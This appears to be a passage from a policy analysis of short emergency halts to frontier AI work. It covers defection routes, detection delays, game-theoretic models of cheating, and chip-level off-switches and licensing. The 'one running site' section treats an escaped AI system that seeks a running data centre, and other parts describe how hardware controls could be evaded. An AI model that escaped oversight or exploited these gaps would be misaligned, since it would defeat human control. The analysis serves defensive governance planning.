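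The group expects this to be fairly easy to enforce within one country. If penalties were harsh, staff interviews and whistleblower protections might be enough, though the group would prefer auditors with the same access as a senior employee. It acknowledges that companies could still generate training data in advance and use it after the halt, and that their researchers would keep finding ways to run models more efficiently.

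A commenter under the AI Futures Project's post objected that no law allows the government to do this. Existing statutes don't mention training runs or the division of compute. The Supreme Court recently ruled that the president's emergency economic powers, which look like the obvious tool, do not authorise peacetime tariffs, which suggests that judges would also resist their use here. The commenter estimated that a new law and the rules to apply it would take four to six years. Another reader replied that Congress can pass emergency bills in days, as it did after the September 2001 attacks.

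History supports the second reader on speed. Congress passed the 1933 banking law five days after Roosevelt took office and the airline aid act 11 days after the September 11 attacks. But 11 days is most of a two-week halt, so even at that speed the government would have to rely on existing powers at first. In June 2026 the Commerce Department found such a power within a day, but it covered only access to two models. That doesn't show the department could stop a company from training a model in the United States, though a company might well comply first and sue later.

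### How quickly each kind of defection could begin

A defector could start within minutes by some routes and only after years by others.

| Route | Likely time to start | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Running an open-weight model | None | Gives only abilities that already exist |
| Restarting a paused training run | Minutes if the chips stayed on; perhaps days after a full power-down | Staff have to take part |
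| Copying weights abroad | Minutes to hours | Needs chips at the other end |
| Renting chips outside the halt | Minutes for a few, probably weeks for many | Tight supply |
| Using undeclared chips | None if they are already running | Many are in small lots |
| Installing chips already delivered | Weeks to about three months | Needs a building and power |
| Building a new data centre | About four months to 3.6 years | Construction and electricity |

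The times for the last two routes come from actual projects. The others are mostly estimates based on how the technology works, because nobody has yet had to break an AI halt.

People who already have an open-weight model need no time to get started, and all the big American cloud companies offer such models. A halt that cut access to one company's model would therefore leak from the first minute, because users could switch to an open-weight one. This matters less for a halt on training, because running an old model does not produce a better one. A chip shutdown would stop people from running these models wherever the chips' owners complied.

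Restarting a paused training run is routine work. Large runs often break down, so developers save the state of the model at short intervals and continue from the last saved copy. Meta reported in 2024 that its Llama 3 training run on 16,384 chips stopped 466 times over 54 days, but more than 90% of that time still went into useful training. The interruptions took up less than 130 hours in all, an average of at most about 17 minutes each.

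Meta's engineers were restarting machines that were warm, connected and fully staffed. After two weeks without power, a site would have to restore its cooling and networks and probably replace some failed parts, and this work might take hours or days. A milder halt would be quicker to break. If companies kept their chips on to serve customers, as the AI Futures Project suggests, a defector would only have to switch some of them to other work.

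Copying a model to another country takes little longer. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte. A ten-gigabit-per-second connection can transfer that in about 13 minutes, and a one-gigabit connection in a little over two hours. A copy may also already be abroad when the halt begins. The AI Futures Project considers American companies far from secure against theft by other states, and Barnett and colleagues say protecting weights needs significant further work. A thief or a disloyal branch office would still need enough chips to run the model, so this route depends on one of the others.

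One of those is renting. The 18% of compute outside the United States and China would have been about 3.6 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, twice what OpenAI was using. Some of it belongs to American companies, which Washington could order to comply. A customer can rent a few chips from a cloud company within minutes, but a large block needs a contract and spare capacity. Supply was tight in 2026, with hourly prices up by about 30%. Very large deals still happen, though. Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, an older SpaceXAI site with about 300,000 H100-equivalents. Renting across borders is also routine. US rules generally allow Chinese customers to use chips in other countries, subject to checks on who they are and what they do.

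Undeclared chips could let a defector start soonest, because their owners may never have received an order to stop. Evidence on smuggling into China suggests a mixture of large and small holdings. Vendors described orders of 200 or 300 chips at a time and one of 2,000, while American prosecutors allege that a single scheme diverted servers worth $2.5 billion. Small lots are of limited use for frontier training unless someone can connect them.

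The Chinese government may be able to find smuggled chips that the US government can't. Selling them is legal in China, and in 2024 reporters from two American newspapers each found dozens of dealers offering them fairly openly. If China took part in a halt, its officials could probably trace many of them. Smuggled chips are therefore most dangerous to a halt that China hasn't joined, and such a halt wouldn't cover the rest of China's chips either.

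Companies also have a reserve of chips they have bought but not yet switched on. Of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025, 12 to 16 million were in operation. The remaining 4 to 8 million are comparable to everything the five leading labs were using. The range is wide because Epoch had to assume how long installation takes. CoreWeave, a cloud company, said in May 2025 that it took about three months after delivery to start earning money from a chip, and by late 2025 this had fallen to weeks. An order that covered only operating data centres would miss these chips, and some of them would be ready before a two-week halt ended.

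Building a data centre from scratch takes too long to matter in a short halt. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) cites Epoch's figures of about four months for the fastest frontier data centre so far and 12 months for the fastest planned one-gigawatt site. *A New Map Tracks the Race to Build Massive AI Data Centers* (GlobeSt, 2026) gives a range of just over a year to about 3.6 years for the largest facilities. Developers can save time on electricity, often the slowest part. SpaceXAI's predecessor xAI put gas turbines for Colossus 2 just across the state border in Mississippi, possibly because it expected faster approval there.

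Four months is also the notice that Finke recommends requiring from a state before it leaves an AI treaty, so that the others have time to respond if an outsider starts to build. That works for an agreement meant to last for years, but in a short suspension, a party that restarts its own chips would be running them again before the others could respond.

### Where the delay comes from

In the trade embargoes, the defector first had to obtain the restricted good. Even Iran's gold traders, who had partners ready in Dubai, needed about a month. Only three of the seven routes in the table (renting, installing and building) involve that sort of delay. In the other four, the defector already has the chips, the model or both.

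In an AI halt, deciding to defect and hiding it would cause most of the delay. An executive has to give the order, and engineers have to carry it out knowing the risk to themselves. During a visible emergency, many might refuse. A government that wants to defect faces less of this resistance, but it may first want to see whether its rivals comply.

A secret run takes longer to start than an open one. A company that doesn't mind being caught could resume in minutes, while one that wants to keep its run secret needs a site that others don't watch and a small group of people it trusts. A sudden emergency leaves little time to arrange this, so breaches in the first days would probably be open or carried out by parties that had prepared before the halt. Announcing a halt weeks in advance would give more people time to prepare.

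### How soon others would notice

Nobody seems to have measured how long it takes outsiders to notice that an idle AI data centre has restarted, so the delays in this table are estimates based on what each method can detect.

| Method | What it can reveal | Likely delay | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sending requests to a model | Whether a public service is running | Minutes | Anyone with an account can do it |
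| Electricity readings | Whether a whole site is on | Minutes for the supplier, unknown for outsiders | Meters exist; sharing between states would need an agreement |
| Satellite images | New buildings and cooling equipment | Weeks or months | Epoch covers 99 sites |
| Inspectors and cameras | Whether chips are present and running | Immediate on site, otherwise until the next visit | Possible wherever the host gives access |
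| Reports from the chips themselves | Location and possibly use | Potentially minutes | Not ready |
| Whistleblowers | Almost anything | Unpredictable | Possible now |

A rise in electricity use is the quickest sign that a whole site has come back on. Colossus 2 at full load draws more power than San Diego does on average, and a power company can't overlook a customer of that size. But in an international halt, that power company would be in the defector's own country, and other governments would learn of the increase only if someone passed on the readings.

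Power readings are much less useful when some work is still allowed, because a chip can draw similar amounts of power whether it is training a forbidden model or answering permitted questions. Scher and Thiergart think it would be difficult to distinguish the two by power use alone if a capable state were trying to deceive the inspectors. It might become feasible if inspectors also had temporary access to the code, which would give them correctly labelled examples to compare with.

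Satellite images are good for finding large sites but poor for showing what happens inside them. Epoch AI often estimates a site's capacity from its visible cooling equipment. Its *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) explains that about 80% of its power estimates should be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, so a site estimated at 700 MW could easily have a capacity of 500 or 980 MW. The cooling equipment is visible whether the chips are on or off, so the figures describe how much power a site could draw, not how much it is drawing. Epoch uses thermal images of some sites, which might show whether they are giving off heat. Sites below about 100 MW are harder to find.

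Inspectors can already count chips, install cameras and check that nothing leaves, provided they have permission and enough staff. If they visited each site once a week, a restart at a random time would go unnoticed for three and a half days on average. An inspector or camera permanently in the building would reduce that delay to nearly zero. Covering a few dozen of the largest sites this way seems manageable, but covering several hundred would require an organisation that doesn't exist.

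Inspectors can also count only the chips they find on site. Epoch cites a Bloomberg investigation into the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed, which had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors. Nvidia's own check of Megaspeed's sites accounted for about 86,000. The check did not show where the remaining 50,000 or so had gone, or whether they had reached China.

Chips that report on themselves would solve part of this problem. A chip could prove roughly where it is by how fast it answers signals from servers in known places. To trust the answer, inspectors have to know that nobody has extracted the secret key that identifies the chip, and Scher and Thiergart doubt that present chips are secure enough. In 2024 they thought that engineers could design and test one type of protective device in under two years and then add it to existing chips. In 2026 the AI Futures Project still listed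 such hardware among the things governments should develop. Around the same time, the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, recommended that the United States use its talks with China to prepare verification measures.

Hidden chips take the longest to discover. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Epoch published its analysis of this mismatch in September 2026, at least eight months after the last shipments. Prosecutions are also slow. In the largest smuggling case, officials had blocked deliveries to the intermediary long before the public learned of the charges. Epoch assumes that investigators and reporters have found about a quarter of all smuggled compute. The true share is unknown, so Epoch based its figure partly on research into tax evasion and corporate fraud.

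An emergency halt between states would probably have to be cruder than a domestic one. The AI Futures Project suggests that, without preparation, each country might have to shut down the large majority of its AI chips temporarily. Inspectors can confirm that a data center is switched off much more easily than they can confirm that a running one is being used only as the agreement allows. Hospitals, banks and everyone else who relies on those chips would lose access to them, so the pressure to switch them back on would start on the first day.

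## Models of the gain from defecting during a short halt

The owner of a halted data centre could restart it within minutes or days, but has little reason to do so unless a few weeks of forbidden work would be useful. In a truce between two countries racing to build stronger AI, a country that cheats gains the progress it makes before the other side responds or the truce ends, which is probably not much if the halt lasts about a month. If the halt is meant to deny computing power to an AI system that has escaped control, an operator who restarts may gain almost nothing and still defeat the halt.

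### How a follower catches a halted leader

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models the race between a leading country and a follower six months behind. The model places each country's AI on a scale from 0 to 1. At 0, AI can do all machine-learning engineering by itself, and at 1 it surpasses human scientists in every field. A leader working at full speed takes 18 months to get from 0 to 1.

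The follower advances through its own research and by picking up knowledge that the leader has already developed, which Gan calls diffusion. In the simplest version of the model, the follower's speed is

a + δG

where a is the speed of its own research, G is the gap in capability, and δ is the share of the gap that diffusion closes each month. If the leader halts, the follower's own research keeps closing the gap at the same rate, but diffusion slows down because there is less and less left to learn. The follower draws level after

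T = ln(1 + δG/a) / δ

months. This catch-up time is always longer than the number of months by which the follower was behind. A country six months behind was covering the ground as fast as the leader only because it was learning from the leader, and near the end it has to work almost alone.

Gan takes the six-month lag and a 12-month catch-up time from the AI Futures Project, and calculates that for the two to be consistent, diffusion would have to close 10.6% of the gap each month and at first supply 81% of the follower's progress. Nobody has measured this share, and the estimate is sensitive to the assumed lead. In the simple version above, a 12-month catch-up time implies a diffusion share of 94% if the lead is four months and 58% if it is eight.

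The catch-up time also falls as a pause goes on, even if both countries comply. Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months, whether or not there is a pause, and that the research speed it supports doubles every year. A follower that waits a year before cheating therefore faces the same gap but can do research twice as fast. The six-month doubling time may be a little short. Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock of AI compute roughly tripled in 2025, which implies a doubling about every seven and a half months.

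| When the follower starts to cheat | Catch-up time | Discoveries needed per month | Value of the agreement after monitoring costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 12.00 months | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| Month 6 | 10.25 months | 0.037 | 1.49 |
| Month 12 | 8.61 months | 0.045 | 1.30 |
| Month 18 | 7.10 months | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| Month 24 | 5.74 months | 0.067 | 0.70 |

### How long monitoring is worth its cost

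The last two columns of the table come from a second part of the model, in which both governments decide whether to sign and then whether to comply. In Gan's worked example, each country gets a value of 2.5 if both pause and 1.0 if both race. A country that cheats without being caught gets 3.2 and leaves the other with 0.6. If the other country finds out in time, it restarts its own programme, and both are racing again and get 1.0 each. Gan chose these values for illustration.

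With these payoffs, a 32% chance of discovery is enough to remove the incentive to cheat, because 0.68 × 3.2 + 0.32 × 1.0 is about 2.5, the same as the payoff from complying. This provides only weak security, because a government that cheated anyway, through misjudgement or because it valued victory more than Gan assumes, would succeed 68% of the time.

Inspectors have to discover cheating within the response window, which here is the catch-up time minus the time the leader needs to restart. As the window shrinks, they have to work faster to keep the chance of discovery at 32%, and faster inspection costs more. Neither country will pay more than 1.5 for it, which is how much more each gains from pausing together than from racing. At the costs Gan assumes, monitoring reaches that limit 18.9 months into the pause, when the window has shrunk to 6.89 months. Inspectors could still deter cheating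 after that, but both governments would rather race than pay for the inspections.

The figure of 18.9 months depends heavily on the assumed cost of monitoring. If monitoring cost half as much, both countries would find the agreement worthwhile until month 31.8 of a 36-month pause. If it cost twice as much, they would never sign. If the leader took one month to restart, the date would move up to month 14.8. Gan describes these dates as boundaries that follow from the chosen inputs and warns against reading them as forecasts of how long a treaty would last.

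### Applying the model to 30 days

Gan's analysis concerns a pause of three years and does not consider a short emergency halt. Its condition for keeping the lead is general, though, and simple to apply to 30 days. The leader is still ahead when it restarts if

min(D + ℓ, R) < T

where D is the time it takes to detect the cheating, ℓ is the time the leader then needs to restart, R is how much of the agreed pause remains and T is the follower's catch-up time. The leader stops waiting either when it has responded to an alarm or when the pause ends, whichever comes first.

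If the follower cheats from the first hour of a 30-day halt and nobody ever notices, D is infinite but R is only one month, so the left side of the condition is one month. The follower needs 12 months to catch up. Even if it had as much computing power as the leader and relied entirely on its own research, it would need 4.4 months to make up a six-month lag. In both cases the leader stays ahead without any monitoring, even if it needs another month to restart after the halt.

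With Gan's inputs, a follower that cheats by working secretly for a month closes about an eighth of the capability gap and cuts its lag from six months to about five, or to about 4.6 with equal computing power. A government might value that month over several years of competition, but it would have to weigh the gain against the risk of exposure during an emergency. The catch-up time hardly changes during so short a halt, falling by about nine days a month in the first six months.

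A follower that cheats undetected for the whole month keeps working while the leader is stopped, just as it would if the leader had halted alone, so the same numbers apply to both cases. On this model, the United States could stop for 30 days without any agreement and lose about a month of a six-month lead. That loss is real, but much smaller than the one people usually have in mind when they warn that a unilateral pause would let China win the race.

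Monitoring designed for a long pause would add almost nothing to the safety of a month-long halt. At the rate that deters cheating at the start of Gan's pause, inspectors would have about a 3% chance of finding a secret programme within 30 days. They would have to work 12 times as fast to raise that chance to 32%. A short halt between a clear leader and a follower is safe because there is little to gain from cheating, and it would be about as safe without inspections.

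Complying also brings little benefit. In Gan's model, a pause helps mainly because safety research continues while capability does not advance. A month of this research at the normal level of effort reduces the risk at each later stage by only about 8%. Governments would need a different reason for a 30-day halt, such as an attack in progress, and a halt in response to an attack may not closely resemble the race Gan models.

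### Closer rivals and longer halts

The inputs are the obvious weakness. Gan takes several of them, including the 18-month takeoff, from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, which offered the numbers "for the sake of example" and said it was highly uncertain about how fast AI would advance. But the 30-day result doesn't need the inputs to be accurate. A follower could overtake within the halt only if the true catch-up time were less than a quarter of the shorter of the two estimates, 4.4 months.

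The six-month lag matters more. For a rival with the leader's computing power and no diffusion, Gan's equations reduce to

T = 12 × log₂(2 − 2^(−L/12))

where L is the rival's lag in months.

| Rival's lag | Time to catch a halted leader |
|---|---|
| 6 months | 4.4 months |
| 3 months | 2.6 months |
| 2 months | 1.8 months |
| 1 month | 29 days |

A rival one month behind could therefore catch up the day before a 30-day halt ended. In November 2026 Amodei wrote that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese models, in a passage reproduced in StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026). If he is right, leads are smallest between companies in the same country, where a government can most easily enforce a halt.

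When two countries are equally capable, a cheat has no gap to close, so the first day of secret work puts it ahead. For this case, Gan therefore measures how large a lead the cheat would need for it to be decisive. If it would need 12 months of full-speed progress, the two countries can sustain an agreement for 12.4 months, but if it would need only six, they can't sustain one at all at the assumed monitoring cost. A cheat in a 30-day halt would gain a lead of about one month, well short of either figure.

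The value of a month's lead depends on when the halt happens. In the model, progress speeds up as AI takes over more of the research, so the first month of the 18-month takeoff covers just over 1% of the capability scale and the last month covers about 25%. Breaking the halt early in the takeoff would do almost no harm, but the temptation to break it could be very strong near the end, when an emergency is perhaps also most likely.

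Theft would also remove the cushion provided by a follower's lag. Capabilities diffuse gradually in the model, but someone could copy the leader's weights abroad in minutes or hours and immediately have the paused leader's most advanced system. A six-month lag would then disappear, provided the thief had enough chips to run the system and continue training it. An emergency might make theft more likely, since many people would be changing settings and moving data under pressure.

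Extensions are a more ordinary danger, because a 30-day halt meets the condition by ending soon, and each extension postpones the end. Suppose two governments renew a halt every 30 days. At each renewal the remaining pause is one month, well below any catch-up time in the model, so the agreement always appears safe. But a follower that has cheated since the first day keeps its progress and, with equal computing power, would overtake the leader in the fifth period. The leader would not expect this, because it would be calculating the catch-up time from the original gap, unaware that the gap had shrunk.

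If a 30-day halt overran in the same proportion as the bird flu pause, it would last about six months, longer than the 4.4 months an equally equipped follower needs. Gan does not model repeated renewals but suggests they could help as well as harm, because countries that expect to deal with each other again have more reason to cooperate. Detection would then matter from the second or third renewal on.

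A near end date also protects the leader only if the leader restarts. In Gan's main example it does so willingly, because racing is worth 1.0 and waiting while the other side advances is worth 0.6. Gan also solves the game with the much higher risks of the underlying scenario, in which two countries that race from the start have an 80% chance of catastrophe. A leader facing those odds would rather let the follower go ahead than race, and its threat to restart becomes believable only after 6.1 months of safety research. A government that believed those odds might hesitate to restart on day 30, and a follower that guessed this would have more reason to cheat.

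However, the condition may be stricter than necessary, since Gan treats a country as having lost its position once a rival passes the level at which it paused. In the same calibration, a leader that waited out a 36-month pause while the follower cheated throughout would fall behind but still reach the top of the scale first, in month 39.6. This is because the leader would restart with three years' worth of new chips, and the follower, once ahead, would have nobody to learn from.

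### Cheating when only pretraining stops

The halts modeled so far stop all capability work. A company would gain much less by cheating on a narrower halt, such as one that covers only pretraining. The AI Futures Project's median estimate of the time Anthropic lost to its six-week pretraining delay is two to three days, or 5–7% of the delay's length. If the same ratio held for a 30-day halt, a company that secretly kept pretraining would gain about two days on one that complied.

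The ratio is so low because other research continues while pretraining is halted. Engineers can still post-train existing models, run experiments and prepare data, then use the results when pretraining resumes. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed common limits on how good pretrained models may become at predicting text. According to *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026), he names advances outside pretraining as one difficulty with the idea.

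Lifland compares the delay with a waiting period, a rule that a company may not use a new model for its own AI research until some time after training it. The same forecasting model gives these medians:

| Restriction | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait for each new model | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60- to 90-day wait for each new model | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

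Gould and Bostock (2026) used the same group's takeoff model in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* and found that a 14-day wait would postpone superintelligence by 37 days. They, too, explain that research continues during the wait with a model only slightly behind the newest one. A 14-day wait thus has several times the effect of a six-week stop to pretraining. This comparison somewhat overstates the wait's relative effect, because the rule would apply to every new model throughout the takeoff, whereas Anthropic's delay happened once.

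All these figures are medians of wide distributions from one forecasting model. They are compatible with Amodei's description of the six weeks as "very substantial" in a race this close, because a company can lose customers and prestige by releasing a model six weeks late even if the arrival of dangerous capabilities barely moves. A commenter under StanislavKrym's post wondered whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining a set of models and would have spent those weeks on post-training anyway. If so, the delay may have set the company back even less than the estimate suggests.

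The gain from cheating on a halt is roughly the progress that compliant developers lose. If 30 days without pretraining set a developer back by two days, a rival has little reason to cheat, but the halt also delays dangerous capabilities by only about two days. If all capability research stops for 30 days, compliant developers lose 30 days of progress, and a cheat can gain up to a month. Any halt that delays dangerous capabilities for long will therefore tempt developers to cheat, so their compliance with a pretraining pause would be weak evidence of how they would behave in a full halt.

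### Breakout times of two to three years

Some proposals for a long pause require a far larger margin than Gan's 12 months. They borrow the idea of breakout time, the time a country would need to build a bomb, from the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran, whose negotiators wanted to keep it to at least a year. The proposals would permit an AI model only if a skilled, well-funded team would need two to three years to develop it into one that could do something gravely dangerous, such as design a pandemic virus or improve itself without human help.

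One reason for such a long margin is that AI progress accelerates. Enriching the second half of the uranium for a bomb takes about as long as enriching the first, but better AI models speed up the work on their successors. The second half of Gan's scale likewise takes only three of the 18 months. A limit at 80% of the way to danger would therefore leave much less than a fifth of the time. Forecasts of that remaining time are also poor, and institutions are slow to act. If the true time is a third of the forecast, inspectors who planned for three years still have a year to respond, while those who planned for one year have four months.

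Applying the rule now would be drastic. If fully autonomous self-improvement is only a year or two away, as some supporters of a pause believe, then the strongest existing models already exceed the limit. Governments would have to destroy their weights or restrict chips severely enough to make further progress very slow. That would not be a short suspension, because a company can switch its chips back on after a month but can't recover its weights after deleting every copy.

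A smaller margin is enough for a 30-day halt because the halt ends on a fixed date, whether or not anyone detects cheating. Allowing for the same threefold error, planners would want an estimated breakout time of about 90 days. The margin of two to three years makes more sense for an open-ended pause, or for a short one that governments keep extending, where safety depends on detecting a secret programme and agreeing on a response.

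The catch-up calculation is incomplete, however, because a follower can build something dangerous without overtaking the leader, and the leader can cheat too. Safety depends on breakout time, or how far each developer is from the danger line. That time is zero if an uncontrolled system already exists. If a halt begins because the best models are only weeks from the line, any developer at the frontier could cross it before the 30 days are over, even though nobody's position in the race has changed much.

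### When one running site is enough

Gan's model does not cover an AI system that has escaped and needs only one running data centre to survive. The model relies on a leader restarting its own chips to protect its position when it discovers a rival cheating, but restarting chips would give an escaped system more places to run. The remaining pause offers no protection either, since the system could use a site on any day of the halt.

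The earlier example of a hundred operators covered a single period. If n operators each have the same independent chance p of defecting on any given day, the chance that all of them keep their chips off for d days is

(1 − p)^(n × d)

If p is 0.2%, the results are as follows.

| Operators | All hold for 14 days | All hold for 30 days | All hold for 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 87% | 74% | 41% |
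| 20 | 57% | 30% | 3% |

The 0.2% is an invented figure, but not an especially pessimistic one, since it gives each operator a 97% chance of complying for all 14 days. With 20 operators, there is still a 43% chance that at least one site restarts in that time. For a 95% chance that all 20 comply throughout, p would have to be below 0.02%, about a tenth of the assumed rate.

For a given daily chance of a breach per operator, the formula depends only on the number of operators multiplied by the number of days. If that chance is 0.2%, the probability of at least one breach reaches one half after about 346 operator-days, which is 17 days for 20 operators and 69 days for five. A government would therefore gain as much by reducing the number of independent decisions from 20 to five as by cutting each operator's daily chance of a breach to a quarter. It would not have to move any chips if it could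 take the decision away from the operators.

The assumption most likely to be wrong is that sites decide independently. If one government controlled all 20 sites and had the same 0.2% daily chance of giving up, the halt would have a 97% chance of lasting a fortnight instead of 57%, but if it failed, all 20 sites could return at once. Real operators would fall between these extremes. Companies under the same law would share many of their reasons to comply, while owners of smuggled chips or sites in uncooperative countries would decide separately.

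The daily risk may also be highest at the start, as in the front-loaded embargo example. Suppose each of the 20 operators has a 1% chance of failing on the first day and a 0.2% chance on each day after that. The chance that no operator fails during the fortnight is then 49%, compared with 57% if the risk were 0.2% every day. The first day accounts for over a quarter of the total risk.

An hour's breach is less serious than a week's because the escaped system still has to reach a running site. With 20 operators, the example implies an average of about 0.6 breaches in 14 days. If the authorities could close each site within hours, the system might never reach one in time. The table gives the chance of a halt with no breaches. The chance of a good enough halt would be higher, by an amount that depends on how fast the system can move.

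An operator might break this kind of halt for reasons other than winning a race. A cloud company might restart because its customers include a hospital, because it is losing money, or because it has checked its own machines and believes they are clean. It would get the whole benefit of restarting and bear only a small part of the danger. The threat of a renewed race, which restrains the follower in Gan's model, would not deter it.

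## What would lengthen or shorten a suspension

Governments can't remove an operator's temptation to restart, but the rules they agree on before an emergency affect how strong that temptation is and how much one operator's decision matters. Most published proposals are for pauses of several years, and some would work quite differently over two weeks.

### End dates and extensions

A halt can run for a fixed term, for a term that the parties renew by vote, or until they agree that some condition is met. Existing treaties offer little guidance on the third option. Finke examined eight arms-control and environmental agreements, counting the two ozone treaties as one, and found that none contains a condition that would end the whole agreement once the parties met it. The treaties mostly regulate how a single state may leave. START, the 1991 US-Soviet treaty on nuclear weapons, ran for 15 years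 with the option of a five-year extension.

Finke grades several ways of ending an AI agreement. The grades are one researcher's judgement, but they show the trade-off clearly.

| What ends or relaxes the halt | Tracks the real danger | Easy to verify | Preserves sovereignty | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed date | Low | High | Medium | High |
| Progress in safety and preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
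| Absence of AI incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| A party's withdrawal over extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |

A fixed end date is easy to agree on because every party knows the most it can lose. But Finke warns that the date gives lobbyists a target, and that AI developers who are confident the suspension won't be renewed can spend it preparing for a burst of work afterwards. Japan did much the same under the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922. It gave notice in 1934 and spent the two years before the treaty lapsed designing battleships nearly twice the permitted size.

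During a two-week halt, engineers would prepare to restart on day 15 by cleaning data, testing code and keeping the chips ready. A ban on these preparations would be hard to enforce and partly self-defeating, because a leader that can restart quickly is also better able to respond to cheating within Gan's response window. Lobbying would be a bigger problem, and with only 14 days before the halt ends, companies would have to start lobbying on the first day.

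The extension deserves more planning than the original term, since all four earlier halts with an announced length overran. Finke recommends that a long agreement last five years while a new organisation works out the conditions for relaxing it, with two more years if the parties can't agree on those conditions. In the same proportion, a 14-day halt would have less than six days in reserve, but the smallest of the four overruns was 75%, which would add more than ten days.

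Officials who extend a halt are asking people who expected it to be over for a second sacrifice. They could make this easier by settling in advance who votes on an extension, when, on what evidence and how many times. A limit on renewals would reassure operators, but the halt would then have to end even if the danger remained. A fixed end date therefore suits a halt to training, where resuming a little early does limited harm. A shutdown aimed at an escaped system needs to last until a set condition is met, because lifting it early could undo everything it had achieved.

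### What happens if nobody decides

If governments disagree on day 14, the default rule determines whether the halt continues. Suppose three governments vote, and each independently has an 80% chance of wanting the halt to continue.

| Rule | Chance that the halt continues |
|---|---|
| Activity resumes unless all three vote to extend | 51% |
| A majority decides | 90% |
| Activity stays off unless all three vote to resume | 99% |

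The governments want the same things in every row. Keeping chips off by default protects the halt against one impatient member, but it also lets one frightened or stubborn member prolong it for everyone indefinitely. A government that sees no lawful way out may then break the halt.

Chips could stay off by default if they needed regular permission to work. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes building thousands of small circuits, called security blocks, into each chip, each controlling an essential operation. A block generates a random number and sends it, probably through the chip's owner, to an authority, which returns a signed licence valid only for that number. If the signature is valid, the block adds to a stored allowance, which falls with every operation. When the allowance reaches zero, the block stops doing its part of the work. An attacker would have to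 defeat most of the blocks without damaging the chip. Fitting 10,000 blocks would take up only about 0.5% of an H100.

Petrie chose this design because nobody can reliably send an "off" signal to a chip that is hidden, shielded and disconnected from the internet. The allowance also returns to zero whenever the chip loses power, so a company that had shut down a site would need a new licence to restart it, which would close off the quickest way to defect. The protection is meant for groups of 10,000 or more chips, so a determined attacker might still unlock a few.

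How fast such a halt took effect would depend on how long the licences lasted. Petrie suggests keeping them valid for days, so that a broken connection doesn't disable chips by accident. If every licence lasted seven days and renewals were spread evenly over the week, the average chip could run for another three and a half days after the authority stopped signing. The last would stop on day seven, halfway through a two-week halt. Licences of 12 hours would stop every chip within half a day, but a network failure of that length could then also stop chips by accident. Because the allowance counts operations, an owner could save some of it by leaving a chip idle with the power on.

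A licensing system also gives great power to whoever signs the licences. *Resourced Authority* (2026) describes the holder of the signing key as the real governing authority. A thief with the key could authorise any chip, and an attacker who destroyed every copy of the key would permanently disable all the chips. Petrie proposes keeping backups in several places and requiring several parties to sign together. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, considers the main objection political, since many states would refuse to let a foreign authority switch off their chips. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) also treats adoption as a bigger obstacle than engineering, and suggests starting with subsidised pilots in health systems and schools.

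*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) describes a scheme meant to limit the signers' power. In its basic form, the rules built into the chips expire after a set time, for example one or three months. All the major states or blocs must sign any new rules, but a majority, or possibly just one of them, can extend the old ones, so no single state can hold the others' chips hostage by refusing to sign.

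This is a sensible protection in normal times, but it works poorly for an emergency halt. If one signature is enough to keep the chips running, a halt requires every signatory to withhold its signature. If the chips need all the signatures, any one government can stop AI worldwide, whether out of caution, by mistake or as blackmail.

### Built-in rules or verification alone

Aarne and Petrie compare two kinds of agreement that rely on such hardware. In a ruleset-based agreement, the chips block forbidden work, and no state can change the rules alone. In a verification-based agreement, the chips only produce trustworthy records of what their owners have run on them, and states punish violations by other means, which may include leaving the agreement themselves.

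Aarne and Petrie think verification alone would probably be more stable than built-in rules. A state that secretly found a way round built-in rules could race ahead while its rivals' chips were still locked. Under verification alone, the rivals could respond as soon as they noticed a violation.

They support this with a simple model of two rivals, in which continued cooperation is worth 1 to each side, and losing the race or suffering a catastrophe is worth 0. Cheating doesn't pay as long as

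U × (1 − P) × W < 1

where U is the value of winning the race, P is the chance that a race ends in catastrophe and W is the chance that whoever cheats first goes on to win. With U at 1.5 and P at 10%, a cheat would need at least a 74% chance of winning. Fast detection keeps W close to 50%, so the agreement holds. If P is above one third, cheating doesn't pay even for a side that is certain to win the race. (The paper gives a higher threshold, but one third is what follows from its inequality.) The result is sensitive to U: a government that values winning at twice as much as cooperation would find cheating attractive at W above 56%.

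Aarne and Petrie make an exception for situations in which a brief violation could be decisive. Verification alone would then be unstable, because any response would come too late. In April 2025 they did not find such situations very plausible, since near-real-time verification might leave a violator only hours to complete the decisive step.

A halt aimed at an escaped AI system may be this exception, since one site that restarts for an afternoon could defeat it. Built-in rules therefore suit a chip shutdown better. Verification alone may be enough for a short stop to training, because a few hours of cheating gain very little.

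### What engineers have built by late 2026

Governments can't yet choose either kind of agreement for an emergency. In April 2026 Ansari rated 20 hardware mechanisms and classed off-switches and chip-enforced licences as plausible but lacking working prototypes. Ansari cites an estimate that on-chip controls would take 18 months to four years to develop, and four more years to spread widely enough.

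A weaker version could come sooner. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) expect that developers could prepare licensing through firmware, the low-level software that runs a chip, within a year. Owners could install it on existing chips, so it is the more realistic option for the next few years, but well-resourced attackers might be able to tamper with it. Al Ramiah and colleagues designed their "pause button" for large training runs, so it would not necessarily stop all other use.

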